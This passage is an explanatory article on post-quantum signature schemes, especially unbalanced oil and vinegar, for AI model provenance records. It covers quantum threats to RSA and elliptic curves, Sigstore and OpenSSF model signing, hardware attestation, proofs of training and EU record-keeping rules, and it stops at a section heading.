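# Unbalanced oil and vinegar and other post-quantum signatures for long-lived AI provenance records

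## Digital signatures, quantum computers and records that must last

A digital signature is a short piece of data, attached to a file, that anyone can use to check who issued the file and whether even one bit of it has changed since. Suppose that in 2026 a company releases a language model and signs its weights, the billions of numbers that training produced. This creates a provenance record, a signed statement of where the model came from. In 2040 a court has to decide whether a model that caused harm was the one the company released or an altered copy. By then the engineers have left and the build servers are gone, so the court has only a file, a signature and the company's public key.

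If the signature verifies and nobody could have forged it, the court's question is settled, but ruling out forgery is hard. Most signatures in use today rest on one of two mathematical problems that a large quantum computer would solve quickly, and such a machine may well exist before 2040. Replacements are available, and they differ greatly in size, speed and age. Unbalanced oil and vinegar (UOV), which Aviad Kipnis, Jacques Patarin and Louis Goubin published in 1999, is one of the older replacements and has some of the shortest signatures.

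### How a signature works

Signing starts with a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a digest of fixed length (256 bits for the common function SHA-256). Changing one weight among billions produces a completely different digest. A good hash function makes it infeasible to find a file that matches a given digest, or any two files that share one. Without the second property, a dishonest company could prepare two models with the same digest, sign the harmless one and later swap in the other. Hash functions can also become insecure over time. In 2017, when SHA-1 was 22 years old, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI produced two different PDF files with the same SHA-1 digest.

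The signer also needs a secret key for signing and a public key for verifying. RSA, one of the two most widely used kinds of signature, can be illustrated with small numbers. The signer picks two secret primes, 7 and 11, and publishes their product, 77, together with an exponent, 13. The signer then calculates (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60 and finds the secret exponent, 37, which leaves a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 13 and divided by 60. To sign a digest of 5, the signer raises 5 to the 37th power and keeps the remainder on division by 77, which is 47. A verifier raises 47 to the 13th power, divides by 77, and gets a remainder of 5, which matches the digest. Anyone can verify the signature using the public numbers, but signing requires the secret exponent, and working that out requires the factors of 77. Real RSA keys use a product of 2,048 bits or more, which is over 600 decimal digits.

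Cryptographers define forgery in a way that favours the attacker. The attacker holds the public key, may ask for genuine signatures on any messages they like, and wins by producing a valid signature on one further message, even a meaningless one. A scheme is unforgeable if no feasible amount of computing gives the attacker a real chance of winning. Attackers can get many genuine signatures in practice, since a company that signs every release for ten years hands out thousands of them. The toy scheme above fails the test. Its signatures on 2 and 3 are 51 and 31. Their product leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by 77, and 41 is a valid signature on 6, which nobody signed. Real RSA signatures avoid this problem because the signer signs a padded digest, and a forger has no practical way to find a file whose padded digest is the product of two others.

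### What a quantum computer would change

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a method by which a quantum computer could factor large numbers. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) uses 77 as its worked example. The method starts with a random base, such as 18, and the remainders that its successive powers leave when divided by 77: 18, 16, 57 and so on. The remainder first reaches 1 at the thirtieth power. Half of thirty is fifteen, and the fifteenth power leaves 43. The numbers on either side of 43 reveal the factors, since 42 shares a factor of 7 with 77 and 44 shares a factor of 11. An attacker who has 7 and 11 can compute the signer's private key, 37, exactly as the signer did. Nobody can then tell the attacker's signatures from the signer's by examining them.

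An ordinary computer can easily do every step of this except find the cycle's length, thirty in this example. For a real key the cycle is astronomically long. A quantum computer can evaluate the powers over a huge range of exponents in superposition. An operation called the quantum Fourier transform then makes the measured output likely to fall near a multiple of one over the cycle's length, and a short classical calculation recovers the length from that output.

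Elliptic-curve signatures, the other common kind, rely on a different puzzle. The signer adds a fixed point on a curve to itself *m* times. The resulting point is the public key, and *m* is the secret key. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026) traces, in computer-checkable form, how a variant of Shor's method gets from the public point back to *m*. For classical computers, finding *m* is harder than factoring at the same size, so a 256-bit key is about as secure as an RSA key of several thousand bits. But a smaller key also takes a smaller quantum computer to break, as Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*.

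*Lean-QuantumAlg* (2026) includes a theorem that a fully specified quantum program, given only a 2,048-bit RSA number that meets some mild conditions, returns one of the number's factors with probability at least 0.99. It also includes a matching theorem for the standard 256-bit curve P-256. With the mathematics settled, the open question is when somebody will build hardware that can run such programs.

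Published estimates of the size of that hardware have fallen fast. Size is usually measured in physical quantum bits, or qubits. These are error-prone, so a machine needs many of them to make each reliable "logical" qubit. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (Żarski, Miszczak and colleagues, 2026) collects the figures up to September 2026. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (2026) adds a November result, and *Quantum Computing in November 2026* (Heffernan, 2026) reports one from the quantum computing company IonQ. Heffernan's article also promotes its author's own cryptography software.

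| Estimate | Key | Physical qubits | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | about 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | 897,864 | under a week |
| Babbush and colleagues, March 2026 | 256-bit curve | under 500,000 | minutes |
| IonQ, September 2026 | 256-bit curve | 19,397 | 25.7 days per attempt |
| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
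| Pappalardo and colleagues, October 2026 | 256-bit curve | 29,588 | about 1 hour |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | RSA-2048 | 1 million | 2.66 days |

The rows assume different machines, so the qubit counts don't form a simple downward trend. The estimates of half a million and up assume conventional superconducting chips with an error in about one operation per thousand. The figures near 20,000 come from less conventional designs. Pappalardo and colleagues, most of whom work for the hardware company Alice & Bob, assume "cat qubits" that suffer one important type of error about once in a hundred years, which they acknowledge is far beyond anything measured. If that error occurred once an hour, their RSA machine would need about 45,000 qubits. For machines built from individual atoms, *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026)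 gives 19,000 to 26,000 qubits for a 256-bit curve and 67,000 to 102,000 for RSA-2048, depending on how much of the work runs in parallel.

Nobody is close to any of these yet. Heffernan gives 98 qubits for Quantinuum's Helios and 120 for IBM's Nighthawk r2. Helios and IonQ's design both use trapped ions, and IonQ's design needs about 200 times as many qubits as Helios has.

Estimates of when a code-breaking quantum computer will arrive are less certain than estimates of how many qubits it needs. Membrey (2026), in *AI and encryption*, cites the Global Risk Institute's survey of experts, whose average odds of such a machine within ten years now range from 28% to 49%, the highest in the survey's history. IBM and Quantinuum both plan error-corrected machines for 2029, though these may not be large enough to break keys. According to Ivezic (2026), in *Aaronson Warns*, the computer scientist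 Scott Aaronson reported in April that hardware experts had come to expect a code-breaking machine around 2029. The court in the example sits in 2040, about four years after the survey's ten-year window ends. The odds by then would have to be higher, so a break is close to the expected outcome for a record meant to last that long.

Breaking current cryptography may not require a quantum computer. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to quantum-resistant algorithms, and said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, quotes a joint statement by US agencies that these advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". British officials have confirmed an undisclosed discovery in similar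 terms, according to a round-up by Tsai (2026), *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*.

The nature of the discovery can only be inferred. The cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda argues in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026) that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, and that the attack is classical, since the agencies mentioned no leap in quantum hardware. Part of the evidence is a passage, reproduced in Garrett's *What do we do with keys?* (2026), telling operators to look for elliptic curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Hurst objects in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry* (2026) that earlier NSA guidance already specified P-384, so the same list would have appeared with or without a new attack. This objection seems right about the list, but it does not address the disclosure itself. A company that signs with a 256-bit curve in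 December 2026 has little reason to assume that the signature will remain secure until a quantum computer arrives.

### Why signing is a different problem from encryption

Discussion of the quantum threat has mostly concerned secrets. An eavesdropper can copy encrypted traffic today and read it once a quantum computer that can break the encryption exists. Membrey notes that nobody can upgrade the encryption on a copy that someone else has stored. Encryption therefore had to change first, and it largely has. The network company Cloudflare said this year that over 65% of the human traffic reaching it used post-quantum encryption, but that authentication, which signatures provide, still had to follow.

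For most signatures, that order made sense. A browser checking that it has reached the right bank needs the signature for less than a second, and forging one in 2035 would not compromise a connection made in 2026. Valsorda now thinks post-quantum authentication has gone "from a later thing to a now thing", because quantum computers may break current signatures sooner than expected.

A provenance record differs from the browser case because people rely on its signature years after it was made. Suppose elliptic-curve signatures are broken in 2033. In 2034 a forger computes a company's secret key from its public key, writes a record for a tampered model, and signs it. The date is part of the text, so the forger can date the record 2026. In 2040 a court sees this record and the genuine one, both dated 2026 and both with signatures that verify. The genuine signature no longer proves that the company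 signed the record, because the court cannot tell whether it was made before or after the break. A company that wants to disown a model can also claim that its genuine record is the forgery.

Babbush and colleagues distinguish attacks that must finish within minutes, while a payment waits for confirmation, from attacks "at rest" on keys that have long been public. A company's verification key is public for years by design, so even IonQ's hypothetical machine, at 25.7 days per attempt, would be fast enough to attack it.

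Unlike the owner of stolen ciphertext, the holder of a signed record can still protect it by adding a stronger signature or establishing its date, as long as nobody has yet broken the old signature.

### What decides how long a record lasts

A signature can be forged from the date *F* on which its algorithm is broken or its secret key leaks, whichever comes first. A court that checks the signature alone on date *C* can rely on it only if *C* comes before *F*. If independent evidence shows that the signature existed on an earlier date *D*, only *D* has to come before *F*, provided that the evidence is still sound on *C*. The evidence can be a timestamp, which is a signed or logged proof that the record existed on a given day, or an entry in a public append-only log.

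If quantum computers break elliptic-curve signatures in 2033, a record signed with one in 2026 and carrying no proof of date is worthless as evidence in 2040, but the same record with a sound timestamp from 2026 remains valid. Even if the company uses a signature that no quantum computer can forge, the undated record fails if a departing employee copies the secret key in 2030. Fourteen years is a long time for an organisation to keep a key secret through staff changes, acquisitions and perhaps insolvency.

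A strong signature algorithm also does not stop a signer from backdating a record. A company under investigation in 2035 could write a flattering account of a 2026 training run and sign it with a valid key, and only proof of when it was signed would reveal this.

The checker may also not know when *F* has passed, because whoever first breaks a signature scheme has good reason to keep it secret. Even well-meaning researchers now hold back details. Babbush and colleagues withheld their attack circuits and instead published a proof that the circuits exist. A cautious signer therefore chooses an algorithm with a wide security margin from the start.

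### How cryptographers measure strength

A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ basic steps, so each extra bit doubles the work. RSA-2048 has about 112 bits. At a billion billion steps a second, 2¹¹² steps would take some 165 million years. But the number of bits depends on the kind of computer used in the attack. On the quantum machine that Pappalardo and colleagues describe, breaking the same key takes about ten runs of roughly 2²⁹·⁵ demanding operations each. These operations differ from the classical steps, so the comparison is loose, but the quantum attack takes far fewer steps.

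For that reason the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) grades post-quantum schemes by comparison. Categories 1, 3 and 5 mean that breaking the scheme should take at least as much computation as finding a key by brute force for AES-128, AES-192 or AES-256, three versions of the standard cipher for bulk data. Categories 2 and 4 use finding two files with the same digest as the comparison. Quantum computers help only modestly with brute force. Grover's algorithm, the best known quantum search, cuts the attack on AES-128 from 2¹²⁸ trials to about 2⁶⁴, but those must run one after another, and using a hundred times as many machines makes the search only ten times faster. NIST still approves AES-128, as Żarski and colleagues note, though several agencies prefer AES-256 for data that must stay secret for a long time.

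A security category reflects the best attacks known when it was assigned, and it can change suddenly. In July 2026 the designers of HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two rounds of NIST's evaluation, withdrew it after researchers published a much more efficient way to compute the secret key from the public key. A milder example came on 30 November, when the AI company Anthropic published a quantum algorithm against the kind of mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of independent cryptographers, explains that at the sizes in use the new attack needs vastly more resources than the old ones. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, likewise concludes that it does not break the standards. The algorithm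 does show that enlarging the keys would add quantum security much more slowly than cryptographers had believed. CIRG advises users to pick the highest security level practical for them and to combine schemes from different families.

There are five main families of post-quantum signature. Lattice-based signatures, such as ML-DSA, rest on the difficulty of finding short vectors in a grid of points with hundreds of dimensions. Hash-based signatures, such as SLH-DSA and the older LMS and XMSS, rely only on a secure hash function. Multivariate signatures, such as UOV and its descendants MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, rest on the difficulty of solving many quadratic equations in many variables. Isogeny-based signatures, currently represented by SQIsign, rest on the difficulty of finding a hidden map between two elliptic curves. "MPC-in-the-head" signatures, such as FAEST, MQOM and SDitH, prove that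 the signer knows a secret by simulating a calculation among several imaginary parties and revealing part of it.

NIST has standardised lattice-based and hash-based signatures. Alagic, Bros and colleagues (2026) announced in May that NIST had advanced nine further candidates to a third round of evaluation. HAWK is no longer a candidate, and four of the remaining eight are multivariate.

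## How model weights and training runs are signed

A released model is usually a folder containing several large weight files, a configuration file and a tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model processes. Changing any of these can change how the model behaves, so a provenance record has to cover the whole folder. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a format that covers the whole folder. The chipmaker NVIDIA already signs its models with it. Methods for recording how a company trained a model are much less mature, and most exist only as research.

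### From a folder of files to one signature

The OMS program computes a digest of every file, usually with SHA-256, and lists the files and their digests in a manifest. For a model with six files, the manifest has six lines and takes up less than a kilobyte, even if the files total a hundred gigabytes. The program signs only the manifest, so the signature algorithm has little data to process even if the model has a trillion weights.

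Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the contents of the signature file, and Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains its layers. The manifest sits inside an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about software, which labels the type of claim and has room for details such as the training data. An envelope holds the statement and its signature. A "bundle" holds the envelope and whatever a verifier needs to check the signature, such as a public key or a chain of certificates. The bundle format comes from Sigstore, an open-source signing project that also belongs to OpenSSF. The bundle is stored as one small text file beside the model.

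To verify a model, a user's program checks the signature on the manifest, hashes the files again and compares the hashes with the signed list. When Red Hat's engineers signed the folder of an IBM model with two billion weights and then deleted its configuration file, verification failed. Separate signatures on each file would have missed the deletion, because every remaining file would still verify. They would also let someone mix signed files from different releases.

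A sound signature still depends on the software that checks it. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, the change log of the signing program, version 1.0 could report success even when verification had failed, and version 1.0.1 fixed this. The same update reproduced the behaviour of an early experimental version "bug for bug", because companies had already put models signed with it into production. Someone will similarly have to keep software compatible with the 2026 format if a court is to read it in 2040.

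### Keys that last for years and keys that last for minutes

OMS lets the signer choose the key, and NVIDIA uses a long-lived one. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. The customer downloads the model, the signature file and NVIDIA's certificate, a signed statement that ties a public key to its owner. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* instructs customers to get the certificate from NVIDIA's website. That works well in 2026, but a court testing NVIDIA's claim in 2040 would need the old certificate, preferably from another source.

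The OMS developers recommend Sigstore's method instead, which they call "keyless", although it does use a key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* sets out the procedure:

1. The signer's software creates a new pair of keys.
2. The signer, or an automated training job, logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority, Fulcio, checks the login and issues a certificate that links the new public key to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model.
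4. The software signs the manifest and sends the signature and certificate to Rekor, Sigstore's transparency log, a public append-only list in which later changes are detectable.
5. Rekor returns proof that the entry is in the log, and the software puts this proof in the bundle.

The certificate soon expires, but the log entry shows that the signer used it while it was valid, so anyone can still verify the signature years later. A company can also watch the log for signatures made in its name that it doesn't recognize. The signer doesn't keep the secret key, so a departing employee can't copy it later.

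However, discarding the secret key doesn't help once the algorithm is broken, because anyone can still read the public key in the certificate. Keyless signing also fits poorly with the schemes covered here, because it attaches a new public key to every signature, and UOV's short signatures require a very large public key.

### Which algorithms are in use

Nearly all signatures on model weights and training runs use elliptic curves. *Building cryptographic agility into Sigstore* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, recounts that Sigstore hard-coded one curve, P-256, through most of its system on the grounds that offering a choice of algorithms invites mistakes. With some web tokens, for example, an attacker could set the algorithm field to "none" and the verifier would accept the token unsigned. Trail of Bits has since helped Sigstore offer a fixed set of approved algorithm combinations.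 The operator selects among them by policy, and the signed file can't change that selection.

A proposed revision of Sigstore's specification lists the algorithms its public service uses. Signers should use P-256, P-384, P-521 or Ed25519, all based on elliptic curves. Fulcio's certificates use P-384, and Rekor's signatures use P-256 or P-384. The OMS program offers a similar choice. According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a signer who keeps the key on a hardware security device must use P-256, P-384 or P-521. Shor's algorithm would break all of these, including the default, P-256.

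Post-quantum signing has not reached Sigstore's public service. The OMS release notes up to version 1.1.1, of October 2025, list no post-quantum algorithm. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), a July interview, the project's lead, Mihai Maruseac, described plans for versions 1.2 and 2 that concern other features. Sigstore is further along. Sigstore (2025) chose ML-DSA over SLH-DSA because its signatures are smaller. It decided to let users experiment with ML-DSA first, and to change the public services only once there was a well-tested implementation. Trail of Bits has written implementations of ML-DSA and LMS. Sigstore (2026) reported in its first-quarter update that the community had proposed a timeline and that the design was still to come. Sigstore later delayed making a new version of Rekor the default, partly to avoid breaking users' software twice, since post-quantum signatures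 will break it anyway.

The plans so far favour the smaller versions of ML-DSA. In March 2026 a Sigstore developer, Hayden-IO (2026), wrote that cryptographers generally considered ML-DSA-44, the smallest, sufficient for most signing. Anthropic's lattice result and CIRG's advice to pick the highest practical security level came eight months later, so the choice may be worth reconsidering.

### How Sigstore could survive a break

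The log offers some protection even if the signatures in it can be forged, as Hayden-IO explains in *Dual-sign checkpoint with PQC signing algorithm*. An attacker who recovers the key of a signer, the login provider, or even Fulcio must still enter the forged signature in Rekor to fool a verifier. That entry is visible to everyone and comes after the genuine ones. The protection fails if the attacker also recovers Rekor's key, because the attacker can then show the verifier a fake version of the log.

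Hayden-IO proposed that Rekor sign its checkpoints with both Ed25519 and ML-DSA-65. A checkpoint is a signed summary of the whole log at one moment. If elliptic-curve cryptography were broken, verifiers would trust elliptic-curve signatures only if the log had recorded them before an agreed point. This is attractive because only one organisation, rather than thousands of signers, has to adopt a post-quantum algorithm. But the proposal is for the new version of Rekor, and the public service still uses the old one by default. A model that a company logs there today therefore gets a proof that relies on elliptic curves alone.

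*Quantum Proofing Sigstore* (Conner, 2026) compares three prototypes built by Red Hat's Kevin Conner. One has Rekor sign twice, much as Hayden-IO proposed. Another adds an ML-DSA signature to every certificate, which older software ignores, but this makes the bundle nearly seven times larger. The most efficient one gathers certificates into batches of up to 295 and signs each batch once, but all users would have to update their software. None of the three changes the signature on the model itself, which uses an elliptic curve unless the signer supplies a different key. A forger who recovers the elliptic-curve private key could produce a valid signature on an altered model, and only the log would reveal the forgery.

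Sigstore's maintainers are now working on a different design, built around the log. *Simplicity through Transparency* (Blauzvern) describes a system in which the verifier needs little more than one signed checkpoint. If it ships, the long-term safety of a record will depend less on the signer's algorithm than on the algorithm used to sign the log.

Any system that attaches two signatures to a record has an open problem. An attacker who can forge the older signature may delete the newer one, and a verifier that doesn't require both will accept what remains. Verifiers have to know in advance that both signatures are required.

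### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't show that the signer told the truth or that the model is safe. Maruseac gives the example of company interns who have sabotaged one another's training jobs by corrupting a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model. If the company then finishes the run and signs the result, the signature is still valid. A buyer can't find the damage by reading the weights either, because malicious behavior appears only when the model runs.

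Google (2025) recommends signing during training and verifying at every later step, which leaves less time for tampering but doesn't stop a dishonest trainer. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2026), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), accepts this limit. Users decide whether to trust the signer, and if a claim turns out to be false, they trust that signer less in future. This is a reasonable system for companies that expect to stay in business, but losing trust matters less to a company that has closed or been sold by the time anybody checks.

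A more detailed record at least gives an investigator more to check. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes signed claims about the datasets, code, software versions, training settings, chip type and running times, all tied to the digest of the finished model. *AIBoMGen* (2026) is a prototype platform that runs training jobs submitted by engineers, records the digests and signs the result, so the engineer doesn't write the record. The prototype handles small classification and regression tasks, and whoever runs the platform can still falsify the record.

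Under the current format, each of these claims needs its own file, and Maruseac expects a model with a long history to collect tens of them. OMS version 2 is meant to combine them. An early idea was to put one signature per line in a shared document, but anyone can delete a line from such a document without invalidating the other signatures.

### Reports signed by hardware

A chip can sign a statement about itself, so the user doesn't have to trust the operator's word. Cloud providers sell this as "confidential computing". The processor runs a customer's program in an isolated area that the provider can't read, and signs a report, called an attestation, of the software it loaded.

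NVIDIA builds a unique secret key into each data-centre GPU, the type of chip that does most AI training. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes how a verifier checks a GPU's report. The GPU and its driver supply a chain of five certificates, which leads from the key that signs reports, through the chip's own identity and its product line, to a root certificate that NVIDIA controls. The verifier checks each signature in the chain and confirms that NVIDIA has not revoked any certificate. It then requests the report, which contains measurements (digests of the chip's firmware and settings). After checking the report's signature, the verifier compares the measurements with reference values, which NVIDIA signs through a separate chain.

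The main processor needs its own report, which on Intel machines is a "quote" covering the software that the isolated system loaded at launch. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a set-up in which the GPU releases the keys for encrypted communication only after both checks succeed.

All of this is on the market, but it doesn't always work smoothly. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports that the standard library could not verify Intel quotes from a pre-production machine because the machine used a different root key, and that the project's tool did not fully support measurements from an NVIDIA H200. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) lists broader limits. The method needs data-centre chips and trust in the manufacturer's keys, and it does not show where the machine is. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026)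 finds a substantial but narrowing gap between today's products and attestation that could withstand a government with physical access to the chips.

A hardware report is also limited evidence about training. It can establish that a genuine chip started with a particular program, but not which data the program then read, unless the program records and signs that information.

Cloud customers check a chip's attestation report within seconds and then have no more use for it, so a signature broken in 2033 would do them no harm. A company that files the report with its provenance record needs the signature to stay secure for much longer. The chip's identity key is fixed at the factory, so the owner can't replace it with a post-quantum one. The company also has to save the certificates, revocation lists and reference values in use at the time, or nobody will be able to check the report later.

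### Proving how a model was trained

An auditor could establish what data went into a model by repeating the whole training run, but few could afford to, and the results would still differ slightly because large runs on real hardware are never exactly repeatable. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check a small part of the work. In Proof-of-Learning, an early scheme from 2021, the trainer saves the weights at intervals and records which data was used between saves, and a verifier repeats a few of the intervals.

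In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) adapted this to treaties between governments. Firmware on AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. Developers would keep enough information about each run to prove to an inspector where the snapshot came from, though Shavit left open how they would prove it. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could train on hidden hardware.

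*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) offers a partial answer. The trainer gives the verifier a transcript containing the data, the code and a series of checkpoints, and the verifier runs several tests on it.

The starting weights and the order of the data must come from a random seed that the trainer committed to beforehand. Otherwise a dishonest trainer could start with the finished model and invent a history that leads to it. The verifier also tests whether a checkpoint *W* has memorised a piece of data *d*, by taking the model's average error on text it has never seen and subtracting its error on *d*. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, this value peaked at the checkpoint straight after the model had trained on *d*, then faded. Claimed data that produces no such peak was probably not used in training.

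Where something looks suspicious, the verifier retrains from one checkpoint to the next and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones. The distance between the two sets of weights, divided by the average distance each moved from the starting checkpoint, must stay below a set threshold.

The checks can take as little as 1.3% of the original computation. Choi and colleagues describe them as heuristics without a proof of security. The verifier also has to see the data and the weights. The memorisation test can confirm that declared data was used in training, but it is poor at finding undeclared data that the trainer added. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the protocol fails when the trainer doesn't know all the data in advance, as in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. This is a serious gap because developers now rely heavily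 on reinforcement learning.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a way to record a training run while it happens. After each training step, a program adds a signed entry to a chain in which every entry depends on the one before. The entry holds a digest of the data and a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step. To make the fingerprint, the program multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix and hashes the result, which is far quicker than hashing all the weights. An edit that leaves the fingerprint unchanged has to alter many weights at once. The program also repeats a random 1% of steps to check whether the declared data produces the recorded change.

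Liu and Sharma's random checks of training steps added at most 19% to training time on models of up to two billion weights. They caught nearly all of the substituted, added or removed data at levels that could poison a model. The chance of detection depends on how many steps are falsified. If each step has a 1% chance of being checked, a trainer who falsifies 500 steps escapes detection with probability 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, while one who falsifies 100 steps escapes 37% of the time. Liu and Sharma spread the false data evenly through the run, and a trainer who packed it into a few steps would be much more likely to escape.

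A more basic worry is that the signing program runs on the trainer's own computers. In the fast version, only obfuscation protects the program's key, meaning the code is deliberately written to be hard to take apart. Liu and Sharma explicitly assume that the trainer can't take it apart. The best-known early example of this technique, a disguised version of the AES cipher, appeared in 2002 and was broken by a published attack in 2004. A trainer who extracted the key could write a false history, and a post-quantum signature would not prevent it. Liu and Sharma also describe a slower version that replaces the obfuscation with cryptographic proof.

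Other proposals make different choices about whom to trust. In *OVIG* (2026), a customer hires a provider to do the training, a committee repeats randomly chosen parts, and the provider gets paid only if every part passes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record the traffic entering and leaving a cluster from outside the chips, so that rival governments need not trust each other's processors. Someone would still have to interpret this raw evidence of computing activity. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes chips that would issue training records themselves, and treats privately checking detailed claims about a model as an open problem.

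Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation was correct without revealing its private inputs, would remove most of the need for trust. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies them to fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model, and has the trainer commit to the data beforehand. They remain too slow for full training. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that training is much harder to prove than a model's answers because it is long, often random and much larger. Liu and Sharma cite a system that needs just under a second per training step for a model with 10 million weights, 1/200 the size of their own largest model.

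No developer is known to publish such proofs for a leading model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that an audit of declared training runs catches a false declaration only after the fact, so if governments come to require these proofs, the records will have to last.

### How many years a record must last

Article 18 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to keep its technical documentation for ten years after putting the system on the market. That documentation includes a description of the training methods and data. The ten-year rule also covers the declaration of conformity, which the provider may sign electronically. The Act doesn't require anyone to sign model weights, but a signed manifest can show which weights the documentation describes.

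The ten-year duty to keep documents has not started yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI inside products that other EU safety laws regulate. A company that launches a recruitment system on 2 December 2027 must keep its documents until December 2037. If it launches another in 2030 using weights it trained in 2026, it must keep the training documents until 2040.

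Since August 2025, a non-EU company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU has generally had to appoint a representative, who keeps its technical documentation for ten years. The minimum retention period for logs of a high-risk system's everyday use is six months.

Liability may matter for longer than record-keeping rules. The EU's Product Liability Directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person's claim normally expires ten years after the product reaches the market, or 25 years if the injury is slow to appear. Trail of Bits also points out that a program signed today may stay in use for 20 years, while its signature could become untrustworthy within ten.

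### What each kind of record needs

The table summarizes these demands. The figures for signatures and lifetimes are rough, and the last column allows for someone disputing the record long after the event.

| Record | Signatures | Signers | Who verifies, and on what | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights (OMS) | One per release, plus one for each further claim | One long-lived company key, or a new key each time with Sigstore | Anyone who downloads the model, on anything from a laptop to a server | 10 to 25 years |
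| Hardware report | One per chip for each session | One key per chip, so thousands in a large cluster | The customer's server, at once; an auditor later, if the company keeps the report | Seconds, or as long as the record it supports |
| Training transcript (Choi and colleagues) | One, on a digest of the transcript | The trainer | A regulator or auditor with AI chips | 10 years or more |
| Step-by-step chain (Liu and Sharma) | One per training step, easily 100,000 in a long run | One signing program per run | Anyone for the chain; auditors with AI chips for any later replay | 10 years or more |
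| Log checkpoint (Sigstore) | One for each new state of the log | The log's operator | Every user who checks a logged model | As long as the oldest record that relies on it |

For released weights, signature size hardly matters because the signature travels with gigabytes of data. Signing can be slow, but the signature must stay unforgeable for a decade or two. A step-by-step chain suits UOV best, because one public key can serve 100,000 short signatures. Hardware reports and keyless signing suit it worst, because each chip or signature has its own large public key.

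## How unbalanced oil and vinegar signatures work

A UOV public key is a long list of quadratic equations, and a signature is a set of numbers that solves them. The signature is short because it holds only one number per variable, whereas the key holds a coefficient for every pair of variables in every equation. Checking a solution takes only multiplication and addition, but finding one is infeasible, as far as anyone knows, without the secret the signer used to build the equations.

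### Checking a signature

UOV does all its arithmetic in a finite field, a finite set of numbers in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide. The simplest example is the set of remainders after division by a prime. For 7, these are 0 to 6, and 5 + 4 = 2. UOV uses fields of 16 or 256 elements. Their multiplication rule is more complicated, but each element fits exactly into half a byte or a byte.

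The public key consists of *m* quadratic polynomials in *n* variables over a field of *q* elements. Together they form a map, *P*, from lists of *n* numbers to lists of *m* numbers. In *UOV Revisited* (Ding, 2023), the verifier hashes the document into *m* numbers, then evaluates the polynomials at the signature and checks whether the results match the hash.

Here is a toy key with two polynomials in four variables, modulo 7:

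p₁ = x₁x₂ + 2x₁x₃ + x₂x₄ + 2x₃² + 4x₄²

p₂ = x₁² + 5x₁x₄ + 2x₂x₃ + 3x₃x₄

Suppose a company's manifest has the digest (3, 4) and the signature (5, 1, 2, 1). The first polynomial gives 5 + 20 + 1 + 8 + 4 = 38, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The second gives 25 + 25 + 4 + 6 = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4. Both remainders match the digest, so the verifier accepts the signature. If somebody had altered a weight file, the manifest would have a different digest, perhaps (3, 5), and the same signature would fail.

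In the toy example, about one random guess in 49 would pass. The parameter set uov-Ip, one of two that the UOV designers propose for security category 1, has 44 polynomials in 112 variables over a field of 256 elements. A random guess would pass about once in 256⁴⁴ (2³⁵²) attempts.

### The secret subspace

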